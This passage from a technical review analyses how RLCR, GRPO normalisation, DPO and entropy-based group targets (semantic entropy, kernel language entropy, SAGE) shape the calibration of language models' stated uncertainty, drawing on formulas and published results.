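where $z_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer is among the accepted ones. The best value for each confidence is the probability that its own answer is right, and the best list contains the $K$ answers most likely to be right. A response that repeats an answer earns nothing. For questions with only one accepted answer, a response whose confidences total more than 1 loses a separate reward for correct formatting.

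This amounts to reporting a distribution instead of one number. If the right answer follows $p_2$, RLCR teaches the model to report only "A, 0.30". A response with three answers can add B and C at 0.25 each, which leaves 0.20 for everything else. If a response lists all four answers, a reader can calculate the entropy, 1.38 nats, from that one response. But the reward again compares the confidences with the answer key, so this entropy measures the model's uncertainty about which answer is right and may differ from the spread of its samples. If several answers can be right at once, the confidences are separate probabilities and need not add up to 1.

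Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three datasets. DDXPlus contains patient descriptions, each with several accepted diagnoses. HotPotQA-Modified has one accepted answer per question but leaves out one or both of the relevant paragraphs. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each of which has tests that many programs can pass. For comparison, they sampled three responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. Top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of the first answer in a list, or of a randomly chosen response from the single-answer model.

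| Dataset | Answers per response | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 ECE | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | one | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | three | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | one | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | three | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | one | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP | three | 1.38 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 251 |

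Coverage measures how many correct answers a set contains. The paper defines it as a share but labels the results as average counts, so the values are best compared within a dataset. Coverage improved on all three datasets, and the lists needed less than half as many tokens as separate responses.

On DDXPlus, however, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. It also fell from 0.50 to 0.42 when Puri and colleagues trained without the confidence term. A likely reason is that the reward counts correct diagnoses regardless of order, so listing the most probable one first earns no extra reward.

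The large gain in top-1 accuracy on MBPP is partly due to a weak baseline. The untrained model scored 0.34 to 0.37 when asked for three programs, higher than the score of the model trained to give one.

Calibration of the top answer was excellent on DDXPlus. It improved on MBPP but remained poor, and it got worse on HotPotQA-Modified because the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so a well-calibrated total would usually have been far lower. The reward allowed lower totals, but the model rarely produced them during training and so didn't learn to use them.

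### How GRPO can distort a proper score

These derivations assume that training maximizes the expected reward. Ordinary GRPO doesn't quite do this, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and a group contains two responses, stating 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score.

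| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for stating 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 after subtracting the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 after also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

After the mean is subtracted, the honest statement still scores higher on average. But the division then makes a small gain count as much as a large loss. Because the event happens more often than not, stating 0.9 gains more often than it loses, so training raises the probability of stating it.

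Larger groups have the same problem. If the event happens, statements close to some value $m$ get Brier scores that vary roughly in proportion to $1-m$. If it doesn't happen, the scores vary in proportion to $m$. Dividing by these two amounts has the same effect as replacing the true odds, $p/(1-p)$, with

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

When $p$ and $m$ are both 0.7, training pulls the statements towards 0.84, then towards 0.92 once they reach 0.84, and so on up to 1. If the event's probability is below 0.5, the statements drift towards 0 instead. The logarithmic score gives the same formula.

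Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed predictions to the highest available value for categories above 0.5 and to the lowest for those below. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the group's standard deviation. They also trained Qwen3-4B with the logarithmic score to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%. PPO, which doesn't use this division, was also well calibrated.

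The calculation assumes that every response in a group has the same outcome, so it doesn't apply directly to RLCR, where some responses to a question may be right and others wrong. Damani et al. and Puri et al. left out the division anyway, so it can't explain their results. *UCPO* keeps normalisation but applies it separately to responses that express uncertainty and those that don't, to remove a similar bias.

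Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to more than two outcomes. Let $p(k)$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given the model's information, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports would receive if $k$ happened. In a large group, the division pulls the reports towards

$$\tilde p(k)\propto\frac{p(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This equals the true distribution only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. If likelier outcomes have smaller $\sigma_k$, the target is too sharp, but otherwise it may be too flat or favour the wrong outcome.

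For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Half of the model's reports are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the other half are (0.3, 0.35, 0.35), so their average matches the true probabilities. Under the Brier score, $\sigma_k$ is 0.18 for the first outcome and 0.12 for the other two. The target becomes about (0.31, 0.35, 0.35), which is flatter than the true distribution and no longer gives the most likely outcome the highest probability. The formula describes one update at a time, and the target shifts as the reports change.

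Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast real events from dated news articles. They trained it with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without the division. With the division, forecasts got steadily worse on both scores during training, while the accuracy of the top forecast stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecasts became too sharp in these runs, although the theory allows flattening.

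## What preference optimisation recovers

GRPO's normalisation can distort a proper score. DPO keeps even less of the score, since each comparison records only which response won. Shi and colleagues claim that such training can't reveal the spread, and the mathematics of DPO supports this for ordinary preference pairs. But when the pairs are uncertainty statements, the result depends on how the trainer picks the winner.

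### A loss on changes

The DPO loss depends only on $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$, the changes in log-probability from the reference model, so it is $\log 2$ at the start of training whether the model starts with $p_1$ or $p_2$.

The first update can be identical too. If the answer is one letter, the normalising term is the same for every letter and cancels, which leaves only the logits:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=z_w-z_l.$$

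If the label favours A over B, the first DPO step raises A's logit and lowers B's in proportion to $\beta/2$, under both $p_1$ and $p_2$. Supervised fine-tuning on the answer A would raise A's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_\theta(A)$, which is 0.10 under $p_1$ and 0.70 under $p_2$. The DPO update depends only on how far the gap between the two logits has moved, not on the model's current probabilities as in fine-tuning. In a full language model, the DPO updates under $p_1$ and $p_2$ wouldn't match exactly because they also depend on internal activations, but the starting probabilities still don't enter the loss.

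However, collecting the pairs can reveal the spread. If a trainer draws two responses and keeps them only when their answers differ, the model with $p_1$ yields a usable pair 19% of the time and the model with $p_2$ about 75% of the time. This share equals one minus the collision probability. DPO averages its loss over only the pairs that remain, so this share is lost unless the trainer records it separately.

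### One reward applied to two models

DPO's ideal model reweights the reference distribution by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose the reward for B is $\beta\log 4$ higher than for the other answers, so that B's probability quadruples relative to theirs.

| | $p_1$ before | $p_1$ after | $p_2$ before | $p_2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
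| C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.43 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 1.15 |

The same reward widens one model's spread and narrows the other's. Even recovering this reward perfectly from comparisons would give no information about either spread.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they lead to the same preferences and the same best model. The spread is a single number for each prompt, so adding it to the reward of every response would change neither. The spread can influence DPO only by affecting which response wins.

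The final spread also depends on $\beta$. Take a question with two answers, a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5, and labels that favour A in 70% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the model answers A 70% of the time, as it would after fine-tuning on answers with those frequencies. With $\beta=0.1$, it answers B about once in 4,800 replies. The developer chooses $\beta$, so the spread after training depends on that choice as well as the data.

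### When one response always wins

If A beats B in every comparison, the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta[h(A)-h(B)])$ keeps falling as $h(A)-h(B)$ grows. The optimal probability ratio of A to B is therefore infinite for any positive $\beta$, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises drift from the reference model.

A dataset with one label per pair always looks like this, for the same reason that a single fixed completion looks like certainty in fine-tuning. The updates shrink slowly as the model separates the pair. Their weight starts at 0.5, and with $\beta=0.1$ it falls to 0.01 only once the ratio has changed by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Training normally ends long before that, so the remaining spread depends partly on when the developer stops.

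The loss also does not determine where the probability goes. Suppose the model with $p_1$ lowers A from 0.90 to 0.45 and B from 0.04 to 0.0004. The ratio of A to B rises fifty-fold, which reduces the loss, but C and D now make up more than half of the answers. Trainers often add a fine-tuning term on the preferred responses to stop their probability from falling. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *GroupDPO* that this term was critical for stable training.

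*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with mixed opinions that fits these formulas well. The researchers chose survey questions on which the majority answers of two demographic groups differ. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each question and built training sets in which from 0% to 100% of the examples favoured the first group's answer. Using questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, they fine-tuned eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from one that almost always matched the Republican majority to one that almost always matched the Democratic majority. They then trained every version again on each mixture.

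A second round of fine-tuning brought all eleven versions to an even balance when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to their starting balance, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to become even. The theory predicts this if each pair compares one group's answer with the other's. When both answers win equally often, the optimum leaves their ratio unchanged. A model that starts at 99 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$ reaches even odds only if the other answer wins 61% of comparisons.

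Liu and colleagues also found that DPO made models highly confident in the chosen answer across the mixtures. With $\beta=0.1$ and a model that initially gives two answers equal probability, a 60–40 split in the labels would be enough to raise one answer's probability to 0.98. Fine-tuning didn't reproduce the mixtures exactly either. When the models answered without reasoning, both methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data, so the claim that cross-entropy recovers the training distribution is an idealisation.

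### Comparing two statements of confidence

If the two responses contain the same text and answer and differ only in the confidence stated at the end, the log-probability of the shared text cancels, so DPO directly trains only the stated confidence. The confidence the model learns to state depends on the trainer's rule for choosing the preferred response.

This example is calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published result. A model gives a particular answer in 70% of fresh samples. To compare two stated confidences in that answer, the trainer draws one fresh sample, records 1 if it matches the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and prefers the confidence closer to the recorded value. The higher confidence wins whenever the sample matches, so it wins 70% of comparisons, whether the pair is 0.70 and 0.71 or 0.10 and 1. A confidence of 1 therefore ranks above every alternative, including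 the correct value of 0.7.

A pointwise proper score avoids this because it keeps the size of the error. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the squared penalty by 0.08 when the sample matches but increases it by 0.32 when it doesn't, so 0.7 has the lower average penalty. The comparison records only a win or a loss, not these amounts. Dividing by the standard deviation in a GRPO group of two had the same effect.

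DPO would convert the wins into probabilities. Suppose the model can state a confidence of 0.5, 0.7 or 1, starts out equally likely to state each, and is trained on each pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards rise by 0.58 with each step up in confidence. With $\beta=0.1$, the model would state a confidence of 1 in more than 99% of its replies. With $\beta=1$, it would do so in 53% and state one of the lower numbers at random in the rest.

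In general, the statement nearest the median of the outcomes wins most often. These comparisons therefore favour the same extreme statements as absolute loss, which are 1 if the answer recurs more than half the time and 0 if it recurs less than half the time.

The trainer can fix this by comparing each stated probability with the share of a group of fresh samples that match the answer. If that share is 70%, a stated probability of 0.7 beats every other value. But the share varies from group to group. When the true probability is 0.7 and each comparison uses ten fresh samples, 0.7 still beats 0.6 in 65% of comparisons and 0.8 in 62%. With two samples, the share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 beats 0.7 in 51% of comparisons. Pairwise labels therefore need a fairly large group, whereas a squared loss on two independent samples is already minimised at the correct probability.

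Another fix is to choose the winner at random, with a probability that depends on the difference in penalties. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this kind of label noise. If a statement's probability of winning is the logistic function $\sigma$ applied to its advantage in squared penalty, 0.7 beats 0.9 in 51% of comparisons. The order is now right, but the margin is so small that training would need many comparisons to detect it.

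### How published methods choose the winner

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, train models to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. To build a pair for DPO, they have the original model write an answer, then ask GPT-4o to score each sentence's factuality using supporting documents. The winning response is the answer with these scores attached to its sentences, and the losing response is the same answer with different, random scores.

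Since the factuality scores are graded, an intermediate confidence can win, unlike in the comparison with a single outcome. But the losing scores are random, so the label treats a small error the same as a large one. Suppose the fact-checker looks at sentences that seem alike to the model and scores 70% of them 10 and the rest 0. A confidence of 7, the average score, then never wins, and 10 wins most often. The pairs therefore recover the most common factuality score for similar sentences, which can be far from the average.

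In practice this LoVeC-DPO method worked well. The table below shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rating sentences in fixed texts. The three values in each cell are for WildHallucinations, Bios and PopQA, in that order. Only WildHallucinations supplied training data. LUQ is an earlier method that measures agreement between sampled responses.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
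|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.145, 0.200, 0.167 | 0.215, 0.295, 0.232 | 0.568, 0.638, 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.091, 0.166, 0.180 | 0.152, 0.258, 0.259 | 0.511, 0.560, 0.527 |
| GRPO | 0.057, 0.085, 0.113 | 0.025, 0.042, 0.062 | 0.570, 0.647, 0.628 |
| DPO | 0.060, 0.090, 0.096 | 0.050, 0.073, 0.017 | 0.604, 0.656, 0.631 |

DPO did much better than further fine-tuning on the winning responses. The objectives' ideal solutions don't obviously explain this, because a fine-tuned model that always picks its most probable score would also choose the most common one. Zhang and colleagues credit DPO's use of bad examples as well as good ones. It may also matter that sentences make up most of the text, and so most of the fine-tuning loss. In DPO, the sentences shared by the winning and losing responses largely cancel, so the updates depend mainly on the scores.

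After one hallucinated sentence, the three most probable scores were 0, 10 and 1 for the fine-tuned model and 2, 3 and 4 for the DPO model. The fine-tuned model's top three make little sense as a scale. The DPO loss doesn't encode that 3 is closer to 2 than 10 is, so the order may come from similar sentences that received neighbouring scores.

These results concern factuality, not the spread of the output distribution. Combining LoVeC-DPO's confidence with LUQ raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, which suggests that stated confidence and agreement between samples contain partly different information. LoVeC-DPO ranked short answers less well in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, with rank correlations from 0.015 to 0.352.

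In Direct Confidence Alignment (DCA), by Zhang and colleagues, each pair compares the answer token's probability only with the confidence the model originally stated. If the model says 80% and the token probability is 90%, the pair trains the model to prefer 90% to 80%, but not to prefer 90% to 100%. The model can therefore reduce the loss by moving away from 80%, even if it overshoots 90%.

The results for Mistral-7B on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, are consistent with such a shift. The average gap between stated confidence and token probability rose from 19.5 to 52.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the signed gap barely changed, from 20.6 to 23.2. These figures imply that, after training, the average signed gap was at least 47 points in one direction. Gemma-2-9B did better, and the rank correlation between its stated confidence and token probability rose from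 0.34 to 0.42.

DCA also changed the models' answers, even though both responses in each pair contained the same answer. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 33% to 21%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions rose from 47% to 64%. The token probabilities used as targets therefore reflected how the models answered before DCA training, not after it.

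*ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this interference by generating the answer first, then training the confidence with the answer fixed. It estimates how likely each answer is to be right from several sampled completions. Its reinforcement learning objectives then encourage the model to state more confidence in responses with higher estimates. The paper reports better calibration and failure prediction on reasoning and knowledge tests, with accuracy largely unchanged.

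Using several completions avoids the problem with single outcomes. But a ranking objective ignores scale, so it needs another term, or a good starting point, for its estimates to be accurate.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a minimum margin between confidences. For two responses to one prompt, with $i$ better than $j$, its ranking loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ m-(c_i-c_j)\big),$$

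where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the stated confidences and $m$ is the margin. If $m$ is 0.2, confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 give a loss of zero, and so do 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is also zero when the group contains no valid comparison. If correctness is what makes one response better than another, this term provides no correction for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

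Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. They calculated confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state a number. For classification and multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

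| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues' explanation, which resembles the derivations above, is that cross-entropy fits the label frequencies, while GRPO, PPO and DPO keep moving probability towards whatever earns more reward or wins more comparisons. They didn't train a model with PPO, so their claim that it causes overconfidence rests on theory alone.

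Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their table only partly supports this. Both methods reduced ECE, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. The clearest decline was on grade-school mathematics, where DPO lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. This could account for most of the change, since accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points with GRPO and 3.1 with DPO, while ECE fell by 2.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

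The experiment gives evidence that fine-tuning can repair calibration. It gives weaker evidence that GRPO or DPO would damage a well-calibrated model, because the released model had already been through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues built their fine-tuning data for open questions from the model's own correct responses, which preserved its style of reasoning. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to the grade-school problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

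Developers can also keep the preference loss and add a calibration term. One such term, CATTO (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026), aligns the model's confidence in its token predictions with how often they are correct. It lowered ECE by 2.2% to 7.6% compared with DPO on data like the training set, and by 1.5% to 10.4% on other data. Like the comparison by Xie and colleagues, this evaluation compares confidence with correctness and doesn't test whether confidence follows the spread.

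### Larger groups of preferred and rejected responses

Group versions of DPO use more than two responses per prompt, which might seem to answer the objection that a pair can't reveal the spread. Leng and colleagues compare several of them. Each method divides the responses into a preferred set and a rejected set and gives each response the score $u(y)=\beta h(y)$. One loss averages the ordinary DPO loss over every preferred-rejected pair, and another compares the average scores of the two sets. A third contrasts each preferred response with all the rejected ones at once.

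These scores still measure only changes from the reference model, so they all start at zero. With eight preferred and eight rejected responses, the first two losses start at $\log 2$ and the third at $\log 9$ for both the model with $p_1$ and the model with $p_2$.

In the offline experiments, the responses came from several models, so the groups couldn't have shown the spread of the trained model's own outputs. A separate reward model selected the best and worst responses, usually eight of each, and Leng and colleagues then discarded its scores. In the online experiments, the model in training produced the responses, and a rule sorted them by whether the final answer was right.

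An online group contains some information about the answer distribution. If A is right, a group of ten responses might contain nine right answers under $p_1$ and three under $p_2$. One of the losses, multi-preference optimisation (MPO), starts at minus the logarithm of the share of right answers, which is 0.11 for the first group and 1.20 for the second. The loss that averages over all pairs starts at $\log 2$ for both.

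Even MPO doesn't measure the spread, because sorting by correctness ignores differences between wrong answers. Suppose A is correct, and one group contains three As and seven Bs while another contains three As, three Bs, two Cs and two Ds. Both groups have three correct answers and seven wrong ones, so the MPO loss starts at the same value. But answers match in 53% of response pairs in the first group and only 18% in the second. None of these losses compares the share of matching pairs with a stated uncertainty.

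Larger groups improved performance. The group methods consistently beat DPO on single pairs in both the offline and online settings. More responses give the model more information about which kinds of response to prefer, and it can use that information without learning how varied its own answers are.

*DGPO* (2026) also trains on groups, and its loss includes an uncertainty term. It pairs each mathematics problem with a reversed version that starts from the solution. Each version serves as a prompt, with three solutions to that version in the preferred group and three solutions to the other version in the rejected group. The uncertainty term is the variance of the model's estimate of whether a solution fits the direction of the problem, and doesn't measure the spread of answers. Another model wrote the solutions, and a checker rejected those it judged incorrect, so the three preferred solutions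 should reach equivalent answers even if the trained model's own answers vary.

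## What a group-level target has to supply

A group-level target reduces several sampled answers to one number, which the model is then trained to output. The samples show how much the answers vary, but a poor reduction can lose that information. Shi and colleagues argue that the number should reflect differences between answers, change smoothly with the responses and keep a usable range. They designed their target, SAGE (semantic-answer guided entropy), to do all three.

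### Six answers, four targets

In a case study by Shi and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question six times and gives A, A, A, B, B and C, yet it states uncertainties of only 0.18 to 0.26 in its responses.

The simplest target is one minus the top-answer frequency, $1-\max_a n_a/n$, where $n_a$ of the $n$ responses give answer $a$. Here it is 0.50, regardless of how the three minority answers are divided.

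Semantic entropy uses all the counts:

$$H_{\text{SE}}=-\sum_a\frac{n_a}{n}\log\frac{n_a}{n}.$$

The entropy of this group is 1.01 nats. Dividing by $\log n$, the maximum for $n$ responses, scales it to between 0 and 1 and gives 0.56.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the counts with degrees of similarity. Let $L$ be a table of similarities between every pair of responses, with 1 on the diagonal. After division by $n$, its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can treat them like probabilities:

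$$H_{\text{KLE}}=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i.$$

This is the *von Neumann entropy*, divided by $\log n$ as in Shi and colleagues' version. Six identical texts give one eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of 0, while six unrelated texts give six eigenvalues of 1/6 and an entropy of 1.

Shi and colleagues compute the similarities from embeddings, vectors that represent texts. Responses that differ mainly in one option letter can have very similar embeddings. If every pair in the example has a similarity of 0.95, one eigenvalue is 0.958 and the other five are 0.008. The target is then 0.13, which is far too low for a model that gives its top answer only half the time.

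SAGE reduces the similarity between responses that give different answers:

$$S_{ij}=L_{ij}\,\big[c+(1-c)M_{ij}\big],$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if responses $i$ and $j$ give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The constant $c$ is a floor on how much similarity rival answers keep. (The general formula also has two exponents, which Shi and colleagues set to 1.) With their default of $c=0.8$, the similarity between A and B falls from 0.95 to 0.76, and the target rises to 0.34. With $c=0$, rival answers have no similarity and the target is 0.63.

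The table below shows each formula's result for this group and for two groups of six As, one with similar wording and one with more varied wording.

| Group | Similarity of texts | One minus top-answer frequency | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | SAGE, $c=0.8$ | SAGE, $c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, C | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| A, A, A, A, A, A | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
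| A, A, A, A, A, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Kernel language entropy cannot distinguish the divided group from the unanimous group with the same text similarity. SAGE can, but it lowers the similarity between different answers without raising the similarity between different wordings of one answer, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. With the default floor, six varied explanations that all end in A get a higher uncertainty target than the group that splits three ways.

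Merging rival options is a problem with embeddings more than with kernel language entropy itself. Nikitin and colleagues computed similarities using a model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, and they gave contradictions a weight of zero. They also proved that kernel language entropy equals semantic entropy for a suitable choice of similarities. Across 60 combinations of models and datasets, their method usually predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. With Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

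### Deciding when two answers match

All of these targets except pure text similarity need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Shi and colleagues compare option letters on multiple-choice questions, check numerical or symbolic equivalence in mathematics, and normalise short answers to factual questions. They acknowledge that these rules can introduce errors, especially when the boundaries between answers are unclear.

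Suppose the question is open, B is "Holland" and C is "the Netherlands". Semantic entropy is 1.01 nats if the rule separates B and C and 0.69 if it merges them, and it can't take a value in between. With a graded similarity between B and C, and identical wording within each answer, the von Neumann entropy would be 1.01 nats at a similarity of 0, 0.95 at 0.5 and 0.69 at 1.

Shi and colleagues are only partly right to object that such jumps make the reward flat within clusters and discontinuous between them. The model is rewarded for stating an uncertainty $u$ close to the target $t$, and the penalty $(u-t)^2$ is smooth in $u$ however the trainer calculated $t$. No gradient passes through the clustering step. The real problem is noise, because if the rule merges B and C for one group but not for a similar one, the model gets two different targets for nearly the same behaviour. When B and C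 really are rival answers, though, a sharp boundary is correct.

### A usable range of targets

Top-answer frequency discards the minority answers, which matters more than its coarse scale. With 20 samples, it moves in steps of 0.05, while semantic entropy can reflect 627 different patterns of counts. Sampling noise limits the value of that finer scale. If a model gives one of two answers half the time, that answer's share of 20 samples has a standard deviation of 0.11, so steps much smaller than 0.05 would mostly reflect noise.

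Dividing by $\log n$ can also restrict the target's range. On a question with four options, semantic entropy can't exceed 1.39 nats, so the normalised target can't exceed 0.46 with 20 samples or 0.67 with eight, even if the model is guessing. Changing the group size would therefore change the meaning of a given target value unless the divisor stayed the same.

Even a wide range of possible targets is useless if nearly all the training examples have the same one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and turned the number of right answers into a confidence label between 5% and 95%. All ten answers were right on 48% of the questions, none were right on 36%, and only 15% of the questions fell in between.

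The registered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right. This filter removed nearly all the low-confidence labels, and after training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.509, down from 0.554. Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled labels stayed at chance.

The model trained on all the questions still stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so less extreme numbers would have been better calibrated. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also fell from 57% to 50%. These labels measured correctness, and labels for the spread of a model's answers could be distributed differently. But any model that consistently gives one answer on most of its training questions would have the same difficulty.

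### How many samples

Entropy estimated from a small group is too low on average. Sampling makes the observed frequencies uneven by chance, and uneven frequencies have lower entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the error. With $K$ possible answers and $n$ samples, each answer contributes about $(1-p(a))/(2n)$, which adds up to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]-H\approx-\frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

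Shi and colleagues used 20 responses per prompt to compute their targets and 8 during online training. The formula gives these errors, in nats:

| Possible answers | 8 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.063 | −0.025 |
| 4 | −0.188 | −0.075 |
| 10 | −0.563 | −0.225 |

The approximation is rough for small groups. Calculated exactly for eight samples, the error is −0.15 for $p_1$ and −0.22 for $p_2$.

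This error grows with the number of possible answers, so it compresses the top of the scale, where the model is most uncertain. An equal error on every question would do little harm, because it wouldn't change their order. The Miller–Madow correction, a common repair, uses the number of different answers observed to add back the missing amount. For the six-answer group it adds $2/12$, which raises the estimate from 1.01 to 1.18 nats. According to *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the correction can reach 0.4 nats with five samples.

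On open questions nobody knows how many answers are possible. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $k$ different answers appear among $n$ samples and $f_1$ of them appear only once, the estimated total is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

For the six-answer group this is $3\times6/5=3.6$, which suggests the model might produce a fourth answer. The Chao–Shen entropy estimator uses the same idea and gives 1.26 nats for this group.

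McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on five models and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from 10 samples with a reference value from 100. Their corrected estimator had a lower mean squared error than plain semantic entropy in all 20 combinations. The difference was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where the correction reduced the error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. A mean squared error of 1.64 means a typical error of about 1.3 nats, more than the entire entropy of the six-answer group. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also criticises estimates that ignore unseen answers, and it explicitly represents the ignorance those answers cause.

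The share of matching pairs, which estimates the collision probability, doesn't have this bias. In the six-answer group, 4 of the 15 pairs match, so the estimate is 0.27.

Larger groups reduce both bias and noise, but they take more compute. If the true success rate is 70%, going from 10 samples to 50 cuts the target's standard deviation from 14 percentage points to 6. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that computes a model's success rate on each training question before fine-tuning. Collecting 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, while collecting 10 took about 32. Training with 10 responses per question still gave an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.18.

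### Samples from the model that will answer

The group should come from the current model, because training changes the model's answers and older targets stop matching them. The model should have the same information during sampling as it will have in use.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that breaks this second condition. In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees helpful information such as a correct solution. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses. If a response includes a stated confidence, the student also learns to match the teacher's confidence, which comes from having seen the solution.

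The paper proves that giving the teacher useful extra information lowers the average entropy of its responses. It also proves that when this information raises the teacher's success rate, that rate is too optimistic a target for the student. A spread measured on the teacher's responses would likewise be too narrow for the student. The paper's remedy is to sample several responses from the student without the extra information, compute the fraction that are correct, and replace the confidence value in the training example with that fraction.

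With Qwen3-8B on science questions, one form of self-distillation produced an average stated confidence of 97%, 48 percentage points above the model's accuracy. Replacing the targets lowered average confidence to 38%, 12 points below accuracy. On questions about using software tools, the change moved average confidence from 32 points above accuracy to 1 point below. The correction was weaker for Olmo-3-7B, which remained 17 points overconfident on tool use. Another form of self-distillation already generates student responses during training, so the new targets only require checking them.

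### How the four targets compared

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each of the four targets, using the same loss. In the table below, rank correlation is positive if the model's stated uncertainty is lower when its answers are correct. The last column comes from the paper's "@50" score.

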